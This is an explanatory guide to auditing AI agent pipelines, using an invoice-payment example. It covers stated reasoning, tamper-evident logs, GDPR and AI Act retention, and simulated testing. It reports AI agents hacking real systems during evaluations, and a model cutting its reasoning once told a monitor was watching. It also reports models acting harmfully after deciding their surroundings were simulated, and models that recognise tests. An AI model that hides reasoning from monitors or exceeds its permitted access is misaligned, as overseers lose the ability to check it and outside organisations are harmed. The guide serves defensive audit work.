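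### Why the text is still worth keeping

An agent's reasoning text is a good place to look for factors that may have influenced its decision. If the intake agent wrote "both entries match, so I'll use the first", the auditor would know to test whether the order of the entries matters. The tool calls alone wouldn't reveal this, because they would look the same whether or not the agent had written that sentence.

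The reasoning text can also reveal intentions before an action does harm. Davies and Bearman recount a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that its system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught the agents if it had been running. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that read the reasoning generally did much better than those that saw only actions.

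The benefit is smaller in some settings. Gema and colleagues used a monitor to detect answers tailored to the user's views. Adding the reasoning raised the monitor's ROC-AUC by only 0.010 to 0.019 when the views came in the user's message, and did not detectably raise it when they came from a tool. A weaker monitor improved slightly in both cases.

The main objection to treating an agent's stated reasoning as a cause of its decisions is that the reasoning may omit what mattered, and pressure can make it omit more. OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to attack a planted target, and a monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. The model was then told in a message that such a monitor was watching. Without being asked to hide anything, it wrote much less reasoning, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor that also saw the tool calls still caught them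 all.

Training can apply the same kind of pressure. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising certain content in the reasoning may teach a model to hide an intention instead of dropping it. If a company rewarded its intake agent for mentioning the entry date, the agent's reasoning could end up always mentioning the date even though the date doesn't affect its selections. It would be safer to reward correct selections and neither reward nor penalise the reasoning.

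How far an auditor can rely on an agent's written reasoning depends partly on whether the agent needs it to do the task. When OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to solve hard maths problems secretly while writing software, a monitor with access to everything always noticed, apparently because the model couldn't solve them without writing out its work. But models can do a growing range of tasks without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute put the model's time horizon for maths without reasoning text at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor. Choosing between two supplier entries is far easier than those problems, so the intake agent could do it without writing anything relevant.

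### How to label a stated reason

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends that researchers who use reasoning traces as evidence test whether the traces represent the model's decision process. An audit record can apply the same principle by storing a stated reason as a statement by the agent, never as the cause of its decision. The entry should give the exact words, the time, the model that wrote them, and whether they are full reasoning, a provider's summary or a later explanation. An auditor should write that an agent acted "because" of a stated reason only when repeated replays support that claim, and should attach the replay results.

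For the invoice, the finding could read: "Before selecting entry 118, the intake agent wrote that the name matched the invoice exactly (full reasoning text, 14 September 2026, 09:14:05). Shortening the name had no detectable effect in 20 replays, but a moderate effect is still possible. Moving entry 342 to the top of the list reduced selections of entry 118 from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20."

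## Protecting, keeping and disclosing the record

The finding about the intake agent quotes a sentence the agent wrote on 14 September. The quotation is useful only if nobody has edited the sentence since, and several people might have wanted to edit the record. The approver, for instance, would look better if the record showed that the approval screen had displayed a register entry dated 2026 instead of 2021.

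A company can't reliably stop someone who controls a computer from changing or destroying the files on it, but it can make changes detectable afterwards, a property called tamper evidence. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) takes this approach and assumes that the machine keeping the log may be untrustworthy from the start.

### Append-only storage, hash chains and signatures

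Append-only storage accepts new entries but prevents existing ones from being changed or deleted. It protects the log from ordinary users and faulty programs. Depending on the product, though, an administrator may be able to switch the protection off, edit an entry and switch the protection back on. The edited entry itself would look normal.

A hash chain makes such an edit detectable from the entries themselves. It relies on fingerprints, or hashes, the short codes that change whenever the text does. The usual function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters for a text of any length, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same result. The software computes each entry's fingerprint from the entry's own text and the fingerprint before it:

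*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *entryₙ*)

Each fingerprint therefore depends on every earlier entry. In the example below, the log of the faulty run has only three entries, and a database administrator has changed the date in the second entry as a favour to the approver. The fingerprints are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Text | Fingerprint in the log | Fingerprint recomputed after the edit |
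|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intake agent selected register entry 118 | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | approver approved; date on screen 2021, changed to 2026 | 7c09 | 19d3 |
| 3 | payment agent paid €12,400 | e2b6 | 50ae |

An auditor's program recomputes the chain from the beginning. Entry 1 matches. For entry 2, the program computes 19d3 but finds 7c09 in the log, so it reports a break there. The administrator could replace 7c09 with 19d3, but then entry 3 would no longer match, because its fingerprint depends on 7c09. If the administrator replaces entry 3's fingerprint too, the whole chain is consistent again. The auditor can then detect the forgery only if someone kept a copy of the old last fingerprint, e2b6, somewhere the administrator couldn't reach.

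*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that authorises agents' tool calls and also numbers the entries, which lets its checker distinguish a gap in the numbering from an altered entry. In Sharif's format, each entry holds only the fingerprint of the one before, so without a signature, an edit to the newest entry goes undetected until another entry follows it.

The administrator could rebuild the chain because computing a hash takes no secret. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature was made with that private key for exactly this text. If the tool gateway signs each entry and the administrator has no access to its private key, the administrator can't produce a valid signature for the altered approval.

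A valid signature doesn't mean the entry is true, because faulty or modified software can sign a false one. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose adding attestation, which is evidence of which software produced the record and how it was configured at the time. If the agent's own host keeps the record, they also want the company to register the entries with an outside log.

### Merkle trees and outside timestamps

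To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, an auditor has to work through all the entries in between. A Merkle tree shortens this by combining fingerprints in pairs. For four entries with fingerprints *h*₁ to *h*₄, the single fingerprint at the top, called the root, is

*root* = *H*(*H*(*h*₁, *h*₂), *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄))

To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the company supplies entry 2, *h*₁ and *H*(*h*₃, *h*₄). The auditor computes the root from these and compares it with the root the company published earlier. The number of fingerprints in a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's length, so a proof for a log of 80 million entries needs about 27. Crosby and Wallach report that a hash chain might need an 800 MB trace to prove that a randomly chosen event is in a log of that size, while their tree needed 3 KB.

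Speed matters little for the invoice pipeline, because an ordinary computer could recheck a year's chain in about a minute even at 10,000 entries a day. The tree is more useful for disclosure. If the supplier disputes the payment, the company can show its auditor the payment entry and prove that it belongs to the log without showing any other supplier's invoices. The software should add a random number to each entry before hashing it, because an outsider might otherwise guess the text behind a neighbouring fingerprint.

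Crosby and Wallach's tree also supports a proof that a later log contains everything in an earlier one. An administrator might restore Monday's backup, write a different version of Tuesday and discard the original. The new log would be internally consistent, but an auditor who had kept Tuesday's original root could ask for a proof connecting it to the current root, and the company couldn't produce one.

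These proofs protect the log only if somebody asks for them. As Crosby and Wallach point out, a dishonest log keeper who knows that nobody will check an entry can change it without being caught. Auditors also have to compare the roots they hold, since the log keeper could show each of them a different version of the log.

An outside timestamp puts a copy of the fingerprint beyond the company's control. The company sends only the latest fingerprint, not the entries, to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both. The company can instead register signed entries with a transparency log, an append-only register that issues receipts. According to Kühlewind and Birkholz, nobody can then deny that the record existed with that content when the log registered it. A timestamp on e2b6 would expose the administrator's rebuilt chain, because that chain ends in 50ae.

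### What an intact chain can hide

A chain can be intact even if the software never wrote an important entry. If a payment bypasses the gateway, the log shows no gap and every fingerprint matches, so the company still has to compare the log with another system's records.

*Mandato* (2026) proposes a test based on this comparison but has no results yet. The plan is to restart the logging proxy and interrupt the service that authorises calls, then count how many of the calls that reached the receiving system have a log entry. The target is 100%, and any gap counts as a defect. That is the right standard for payments, because one missing entry could be the record of the €12,400 payment.

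Someone can also delete entries from the end of a log. Without its third entry, the log above is still a valid chain, but it shows the approval and not the payment. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) reports a short test in which the system detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments. It didn't detect deletions from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be.

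A closing entry that states the number of entries helps, but someone can remove that too, making the run look as if it crashed. The company therefore has to send the record's current length and last fingerprint to a separate system at regular intervals.

Signatures don't stop someone who holds the signing key from rewriting the approval, recomputing every later fingerprint and signing the result. *aiAuthZ* states that if someone with privileged access rewrites its whole table, the change can be detected only by checking against a copy of the last fingerprint held elsewhere. If the company obtains a timestamp every midnight, someone with the key has more than twelve hours to rewrite the record of the 11:40 payment before any outside copy exists. The company could obtain an extra timestamp right after each large payment.

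Signing also can't protect a period that has already passed. If the company introduces signatures on 1 October and signs the whole September log that day, the signature can show that the log hasn't changed since then, but not whether it changed in the 17 days between the payment and the signing. If the administrator altered the approval on 20 September, the company would have signed the altered version, and the signature would still be valid. An outside timestamp obtained in October has the same limit, because it shows only that the text existed by then, not when it was written. For September, the auditor needs evidence that left the administrator's control at the time, such as an old backup or the bank's own record. The company therefore has to switch on signing and timestamps before the first real payment.

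Someone who steals a signing key can use it to sign entries with old dates. Some schemes replace the key at short intervals and destroy the old one, so a key stolen in October can't produce a September signature. This protects earlier entries, but the thief can still sign false ones after the theft.

### What the protection costs

Aegis, the tool gateway with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, also links its entries in a SHA-256 chain and signs them with a separate key for each agent. Its developers measured the delay themselves on a local installation (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026, *AEGIS*). Nian and colleagues report the same figure, but their paper shares two authors with *AEGIS*, so it isn't independent confirmation. A chart in *AEGIS* shows a median of 8.1 milliseconds, and the paper doesn't explain the small difference.

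It's unclear whether the 8.3 milliseconds include signing, because the paper lists the parts of the delay as extracting the call's text, the round trip to the gateway, classifying the call and checking it against the rules. Measurements elsewhere suggest signing would add little. *Authenticated Workflows* (2026) reports about 0.1 milliseconds per signature and under 0.015 per chain update, so signing and chaining all eight entries of the invoice run would take about a millisecond. In *ATI*, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 0.17 milliseconds on a laptop, though nobody measured that system under heavy load.

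*Authenticated Workflows* writes its audit entries in the background from a buffer so the agent doesn't have to wait, but the last entries could be lost if the program crashes before emptying the buffer. For a payment, it seems better to make the agent wait until the authorisation entry is safely stored.

False alarms may be a bigger nuisance than delay. All six that Aegis raised on 500 harmless calls (1.2%) came from database queries with an OR condition, which resembles a common database attack. The rate at another company would therefore depend on how often its agents write such queries. An intake agent that searches the register for a supplier's full name or its short name might trigger the alarm on many invoices, although Yuan and colleagues note that an administrator can make an exception for a particular tool. Aegis also waits only five minutes for a person's decision on a risky call,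 which is too short for an approver who may take two days.

### Personal data and secrets in the record

The record an auditor wants contains much that the company has reason to delete or restrict. An invoice from a sole trader may show a home address and a personal bank account. Approval entries show how quickly a particular employee works. A prompt can contain prices that a supplier considers secret or instructions that the company doesn't want to publish.

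In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires data minimisation, which means personal data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what its purpose requires. People can also ask a company to erase their data. The company may refuse to the extent that it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim, so it can probably keep the record of a disputed payment. It would find it harder to justify keeping a private email that an agent retrieved but never used. The logging duties in the EU's AI Act don't override these rules, because Article 2(7) applies data protection law to personal data that companies process under the Act (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

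Erasing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, just as tampering does. There are a few workarounds, but each has a drawback for the auditor.

If the software redacts sensitive text before writing an entry, the chain covers the redacted version and stays intact, but nobody can recover the missing text. Redacting an entry later breaks its link to the next one. Sharif's draft replaces the entry with a "tombstone" that gives the reason for deletion and the original fingerprint, so that a checker can accept the break. But an administrator who can write tombstones could use one to remove an embarrassing entry. A second person should have to approve each deletion, and the log should record the approval.

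Encryption with deletable keys keeps the full text readable until the company destroys the key. The chain covers fingerprints of the content, so it remains valid afterwards. Destroying the key also makes encrypted copies in old backups unreadable, which redacting the live database doesn't do. *aiAuthZ* uses a variant that clears the encrypted texts after the retention period, keeps the rows and adds an entry recording the deletion. If one key covered the whole month, erasing a single supplier's data would make every other invoice from that month unreadable too.

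If a record stores only hashes, as in Sharif's format, the auditor needs a surviving copy of each text. Hashes also protect short values poorly. A modern graphics card can hash all ten billion possible ten-digit account numbers within a minute to find the match. Sharif's draft states that nobody can reverse its content hashes, which is too optimistic for short, predictable content. Elsewhere, the draft tells companies to look for personal data in hashed form. Mixing a random value into each hash prevents this guessing, as long as the value stays secret. Hashes left behind after encryption need the same precaution.

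| Method, applied to the invoice | What an auditor can still establish | What becomes undecidable or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Redact names and account numbers before writing | the order of steps, the amount, the number of the register entry | which account received the money, whether it matched the approved one, whether one person both started and approved the job |
| Encrypt the texts, then delete the key | everything until the deletion, and afterwards the time and outcome of each decision | what the agent and the approver saw, whether the lookup returned both supplier entries |
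| Store only hashes | whether a surviving document is the one the agent received | what the agent received if no copy survives |

Deleting the key removes access to any facts the company recorded only in the protected text. If the status "superseded" appears only there, an auditor can no longer check the rule on current entries. If the entry also lists the register number and status as separate fields, an auditor can still check the rule years later without knowing who the supplier was. Similarly, if the company replaces employees' names with stable codes, an auditor can still check that nobody approved their own job. The company has to store the list linking codes to people separately, for as long as it may need to identify them.

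### What the law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the organisation using the system. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems. These include the period of each use, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The article doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or any other protection against editing the logs.

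Article 12 is worded so generally that people disagree about how much a log must contain. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors isn't enough for high-risk work shared by people and AI, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor handoffs or weak oversight. By that argument, an approval entry that doesn't record what the approver saw on screen would be legally doubtful as well as unhelpful. The argument is sensible, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require this.

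Two other articles cover how long logs must be kept. Article 19 (in the copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu) applies to providers, which supply high-risk systems, and *Article 26* (in the European Commission's text) applies to deployers, which use them. Both must keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Each duty covers only the logs that organisation controls, so a company that rents an agent should agree in the contract who holds the logs and how it can get them.

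These duties have been delayed and don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the legislation in Annex I. Sharif's draft, dated almost four weeks after the amendment appeared, still gives August 2026 as the start date. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards.

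The invoice pipeline is probably not high-risk. Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, creditworthiness and education, and paying suppliers doesn't obviously belong to any of them. Ordinary accounting and tax law would still require the company to keep its invoices, usually for several years. The logging duties would matter if the company used a similar pipeline to screen job applicants.

Keeping logs for six months may not be enough, even where that is the legal minimum. The amended Act gives the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises some AI systems directly, five years from an infringement to impose fines. A company that deleted its logs after six months could have little evidence to defend itself with. The Office can order an operator to retain data, and its inspectors can enter business premises, copy records and question staff. The Office must take account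 of business secrets and other confidential information when it gives a company under investigation access to its file or publishes a decision.

No finished standard yet specifies what an AI log should look like under the Act. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025, so a company should check its status with the standards body before accepting a vendor's claim of conformity. Such claims need care, since Sharif's draft claims to support the standard but describes it as one on the life cycle of AI systems.

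Financial firms have stricter rules. Articles 19 and 26 let them keep AI logs as part of the documentation that EU financial law already requires. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 lets securities brokers keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system with a time-stamped audit trail from which they can recreate a changed or deleted record. A hash chain alone wouldn't satisfy the second option, because it shows that somebody changed a record but can't restore the original text.

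Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The voluntary framework advises organisations to limit agents' access to tools and data, make people accountable for agents, and define points where a person must approve an agent's actions. A company would need records of these approvals to show that it had followed the last recommendation.

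### A retention plan for the invoice pipeline

With these rules and methods, the company could divide the record into parts and protect each part differently. The periods below are examples, and the company's lawyers would have to set the real ones.

| Part of the record | Form | Kept for | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps, times, amounts, register entry numbers and status, rule checks | plain fields, with codes for staff | as long as the invoice | internal and outside auditors |
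| Supplier's name and account number | encrypted, one key per supplier | as long as the invoice | an investigator, for a named case |
| Prompts, retrieved documents, reasoning text | encrypted, one key per run | 12 months, longer if there is a dispute | an investigator, for a named case |
| Fingerprints, signatures, outside timestamps, deletion entries | plain | as long as any entry they protect | anyone checking the log |

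Each time an investigator opens an encrypted part, the log should record who opened it, for which case and why. The company also needs a way to stop scheduled deletions quickly. In the invoice case, if the supplier complained in the eleventh month, the text showing that the intake agent had seen both entries would become unreadable a few weeks later unless somebody suspended deletion of that run's key.

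## Building simulated runs

A protected record can still be wrong or incomplete. A company can use simulated runs to check whether the pipeline records the right things. In these runs, the agents work on test cases with stand-ins for users, tools or data, so their mistakes do no real harm.

### Kinds of rehearsal

Rehearsals differ mainly in how much of the system is real:

| Rehearsal | What is real | What it can show | What it can't show |
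|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written traces | nothing | whether an auditor could find the outdated supplier entry in a record of this format | what the agents would do or log |
| Scripted tools | the agents | what the agents do when the lookup returns entries 118 and 342 | what follows a call that nobody scripted |
| Tools or users played by a language model | the agents | how the agents handle replies that nobody wrote in advance | how real suppliers, approvers and software behave |
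| Sandboxed copies of real systems | the agents and the software, with copied data | real error messages, timeouts and permissions | how people respond |
| Replay of past cases | the agents, with stored inputs and tool results | whether a changed agent handles an old case differently | situations that haven't occurred yet |
| Shadow running beside the existing process | the agents and the incoming invoices | how often each branch occurs, and where agents and clerks disagree | what happens after a payment |

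Hand-written traces take the least work to produce. Someone can write out run 2291 before the pipeline exists and discover that the format has no field for the entry the agent rejected. But the writer may fill in fields that the real software would leave empty.

A scripted tool gives the same reply every time, so any difference between runs comes from the agents. But it can answer only the calls that somebody expected. If the script expects a search by name and the intake agent searches by tax number, the tool has no reply to give.

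A language model can improvise the replies an agent receives in a simulated run. ToolEmu (2023) used a model to imitate tools, so testers didn't have to build each one. In τ-bench (2024), a model plays a customer who talks to a customer-service agent. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for such conversations, τ-bench has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, each with only one correct outcome under the company's policy. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools. These tasks are closer to the invoice pipeline, where the register maintainer could correct an entry in the middle of a run. Testers can also use simulated tools to test dangerous behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which a second model simulated every tool call, so any systems the tested model attacked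 were simulated too.

In shadow running, the agents process real invoices while the clerks still make the decisions, and the payment agent's instructions go to a log instead of the bank. Somebody has to look into each disagreement between the agents and the clerks, since the clerks may be wrong. The payment agent never receives a reply from the bank, so its retries are not tested. The agents also handle real personal data from the first day.

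### What a thousand traces show

One trace can show that an agent made a bad choice, but not how often it does so or in which situations. OpenAI and the consulting firm Slalom published a worked example that uses simulated electric vehicle orders to find such patterns. A coordinating agent receives each order and delegates parts of it to specialists in pricing, supply, regional rules, factory scheduling and other areas. Every order has a case type, such as a clean order, a pricing exception or a missing component that needs a substitute. The simulation also varies conditions such as tariffs and stock shortages.

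Of 1,000 simulated orders, 992 produced a full evidence file of the agents' steps, handoffs and tool calls. The other eight ended before the software wrote the file, and the analysis excludes them. An auditor should start with those eight, because a run that fails without leaving evidence is a gap in the record.

An automated grader checks each run on five points, including whether the facts of the order support the decision and whether the run asked for human review when the risk justified it. The software then condenses each suspicious trace into a short text, groups similar texts, and ranks the groups by how common and how severe they are. To show where a pattern is concentrated, it calculates the lift:

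lift = (the pattern's share of grouped runs of one case type) ÷ (its share of all grouped runs)

Suppose the agent selects an outdated entry in 10% of all grouped invoice runs, but in 60% of those where the supplier had recently changed banks. The error is six times as common in those runs (a lift of 6), which suggests looking at how the company updates the register. From the trace of the €12,400 payment alone, the error could look like a one-off. The case type also affects what a pattern means. In OpenAI's example, rerouting an order may be right when a component is missing but needless when the order is clean.

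The method could still miss the invoice fault because it groups only runs that show some sign of trouble, and the faulty run shows none. To catch the fault, the condensed text would also have to include the selected entry. OpenAI's example has no answer key, so it demonstrates the method without measuring how often the patterns are right. OpenAI describes the signals as places to start looking, not as proof of a cause.

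### Deriving test cases from the map

Randomly generated invoices mostly follow the common path, so a tester should also derive cases from the workflow map. Every branch, handoff, approval, refusal and retry needs at least one case, and the tester should write down the expected result before running each case.

| Test case | Expected result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| €900 invoice, one current supplier entry | direct payment | handoffs between agents, branch for small invoices |
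| €12,400 invoice, one current and one outdated entry | current entry selected, approval, one payment | selection, approval |
| Invoice for exactly €10,000 | direct payment | threshold |
| Unreadable invoice | back to the clerk | refusal by an agent |
| Lookup times out once | one retry, then the normal path | retry |
| Lookup times out twice | escalation | end of the retries |
| Two current entries | escalation | choice that needs confirmation |
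| Shared memory rejects the note | run stops | failed handoff |
| Invoice and order differ | invoice goes to purchasing | mismatch branch |
| Approver rejects the invoice | no payment | refusal by a person |
| Approver doesn't reply for two days | request goes to the deputy | fallback |
| Bank accepts the transfer, but its reply gets lost | status check, no second payment | payment retry |
| Payment agent tries to read the register | gateway blocks the call and records it | forbidden action |

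The tester has to force the call in the last case, because the agent may never attempt it unprompted. With a simulated clock, the tester doesn't have to wait two days for the deputy.

These 13 cases cover each of these parts at least once, but covering every combination would take many more. Four lookup results, three matching results, three invoice sizes, four approver responses and three payment results give 432 combinations, although many can't occur because a rejected invoice never reaches payment.

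Writing down the expected results also tests the map. The map allows the intake agent to select no entry and the approver to ask a question, but it doesn't show what happens next in either case. The company has to decide this before anyone can judge whether such a run passed.

After each run, the tester compares the run's path with the workflow map (conformance checking) and checks the record separately, because the gateway might correctly block a forbidden call but fail to log it.

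Each case also needs several runs. An intake agent that selects the outdated entry in 14 of 20 tries, as in the invented replays above, would pass a single run of the second test case 30% of the time.

### How many runs are enough

Random runs are better for estimating how often something happens, but a tester who knows about a rare branch can cover it with a single run. If real runs take a branch 2% of the time, 100 random runs have about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of never taking it. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes 149 runs.

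The formula for rare branches, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, also shows how much a clean result is worth. If *p* is the share of runs with a gap in the record, its 95% upper bound is the value at which *n* independent runs would all miss the gap 5% of the time:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 300 runs without a gap, the bound is 0.99%, so at 10,000 invoices a year the company could still have almost 100 incomplete records. If one of the 300 runs shows a gap, the bound rises to about 1.6%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a gap.

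The bound holds only for cases like those tested. If the generator gives every supplier a single register entry, the tester learns nothing about suppliers with two entries, even from 300,000 clean runs. Repeating a case also adds less information than testing a new one. Suppose the 300 runs are 30 invoices run ten times each, and the gap depends entirely on the invoice. The tester then has only 30 independent observations, and the bound is 9.5%.

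To estimate the overall failure rate, a tester needs to weight each result by how often the situation occurs. A plain average of the 13 cases from the map would count rare situations too heavily, because they make up much more of that list than of real work. If 2% of invoices come from suppliers with two entries, and the agent selects the wrong entry 70% of the time, this error affects 1.4% of all invoices, or 140 a year. The 2% has to be measured on real invoices, either old ones or those in a shadow run.

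### What a replay needs

Besides testing an agent's stated reasons, the company can use replays to try a new prompt on old cases or to check that a repair works. Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu (2026), in *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration*, write a run as

*τ* = Exec(*x*, *κ*, *z*, *δ*)

Here *τ* is the trace, *x* is the task, and *κ* is the configuration, including the agents, prompts, tools and rules. The seed *z* is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and *δ* lists any disturbances the tester introduced. They propose storing the seed, the tool results, the retrieved texts and the disturbances with each failed test. They haven't yet reported experiments with the framework.

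For run 2291, the company would need somewhat more:

| What to store | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Dated model version and its settings | a newer model chooses differently, and the tester credits the new prompt |
| Prompts, code and tool definitions | the replay tests today's pipeline instead of the one from 14 September |
| Seeds, if the model accepts them | the agents' choices vary more than they have to |
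| Full tool results, including errors and delays | the lookup returns today's register, which may no longer contain entry 118 |
| Retrieved texts, such as the purchase order | an agent reads a version that somebody has since corrected |
| Shared memory at the start and after each change | the matching agent finds a different note |
| Date and time shown to the agents | deadlines and expiry dates give different results |
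| People's replies | the approver has to decide again, now knowing what happened |

Chen and colleagues collected 380 runs of three agent systems, including 220 failures, in a form that others can rerun. Software between the agents and the model recorded every request, reply and tool interaction without changes to the agents. The researchers stored the system's code and configuration with each trace.

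Stored tool results are useful only while the replay follows the original path. If the intake agent selects entry 342 this time, the payment agent will send a different account number, and the record has no bank reply to that instruction. The tester can then continue in a sandboxed copy or stop and judge only the intake agent's selection.

Even with all of this, a model hosted on the provider's computers may respond differently. Providers usually process several customers' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied. Some providers don't offer a seed, and they eventually retire old model versions. A company can get closer to an exact replay by running an open-weight model on its own hardware. It could also store the model's replies and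 play them back, but that would test only the surrounding software.

A rerun can turn out very differently from the original. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a research model had abandoned a harmful course of action on its own. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it did so in only about 5.5% of attempts. The original outcome may have been luck, and someone who had read only that trace would have thought the model safer than it was.

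### Simulated people are too cooperative

Simulated users can make an agent look better than it is. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested one agent on the 165 τ-bench tasks, with either one of 31 models or one of 451 people playing the customer. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching as much as 77.8%.

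The simulated customers made the agent's job easier. Short messages made up 29% of what people sent, compared with 1% of what GPT-4o sent. The models tended to give all the details at once. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to try another approach politely, while people were more likely to complain. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. In a small trial, instructions to act more like the human participants made some habits more realistic, but the overall resemblance score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

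τ-bench's automatic pass mark also disagreed with people's judgement. It checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. People considered 70.6% of the runs it failed to be successful, and considered a third of those it passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A tester who scores invoice runs only by the final state of the payment system could have a similar problem.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated customers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from the score wouldn't correct the error.

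Both studies are about customer service, and Zhou and colleagues' participants acted out assigned roles. The equivalent in the invoice pipeline is probably a simulated approver who reads every field and notices the date 2021, which a real approver with forty invoices waiting may miss. A model that simulates the register might also invent one clean entry per supplier unless the tester asks for duplicates. The company could base its test invoices on messy old ones and have its real approvers work through some of them. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then checking the conclusions with people on a smaller set of easy and hard tasks.

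### Agents that notice the test

An agent may also recognise a test and change its behaviour as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model answered up to five yes-or-no questions per transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. The ROC-AUC, the chance that a test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial model families. The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted or act on it.

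The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots on hazardous tasks. Where their reasoning was visible, the models seemed to suspect a test in 19% of single-turn runs and in 6% of runs where they acted step by step and saw the results. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. It may behave more safely when it suspects a test, but the two groups of runs may also have differed in other ways. The paper found no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one run, the model suspected a test, reasoned that the testers probably wanted it to follow the instruction, and did so.

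Models that suspect they are in a simulation can also behave worse. Anthropic built simulated security exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Claude Opus 5 took a severely harmful action in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and in all of these runs the model had first stated that its surroundings were simulated. The models were right about that, so the rates don't show what they would do with systems they believed to be real. The simulation was also designed to provoke bad behaviour.

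*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes how an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model. The model had mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

A company can't correct for this with a safety margin, because it doesn't know which way the error goes. It can remove obvious clues, such as a supplier called "Test GmbH" or an all-zero account number. It can also compare the tests with a shadow run on similar invoices. If the intake agent selects the current entry in 95% of tests but only 80% of shadow cases, the tests are unrealistic in some way, whether or not the agent recognised them.

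### Keeping tests away from real systems

An agent can also mistake a real system for part of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September. The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

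Neither Anthropic nor its partner noticed at the time. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching 141,006 old runs after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. That search missed some transcripts of runs with internet access, including the fourth incident, which dated from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

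In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, partly because the models had written that the systems were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their own statements. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing. When Anthropic reran Claude Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

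The model's reasoning could also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results. Reasoning often helps monitors, but a company should also run one that receives only the tool calls and results.

Isolation therefore has to work whatever the agent believes. For security tests, Anthropic now asks partners to block internet access by default, allow only the connection to the model, and verify this before every evaluation. It also recommends that prompts use instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas an agent that believes the now-false description may conclude that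 everything it can reach is simulated.

An invoice test could move real money. If the test version of the payment agent holds the real bank credentials, one wrong address in a settings file could send €12,400. The agent should have separate credentials that the real bank would reject, and the network should block the bank's address. The company should also replace the email addresses in its copy of the register, or the agents may email real suppliers. Before each batch of runs, a tester can try to reach the bank from inside the test environment and confirm that the attempt fails.

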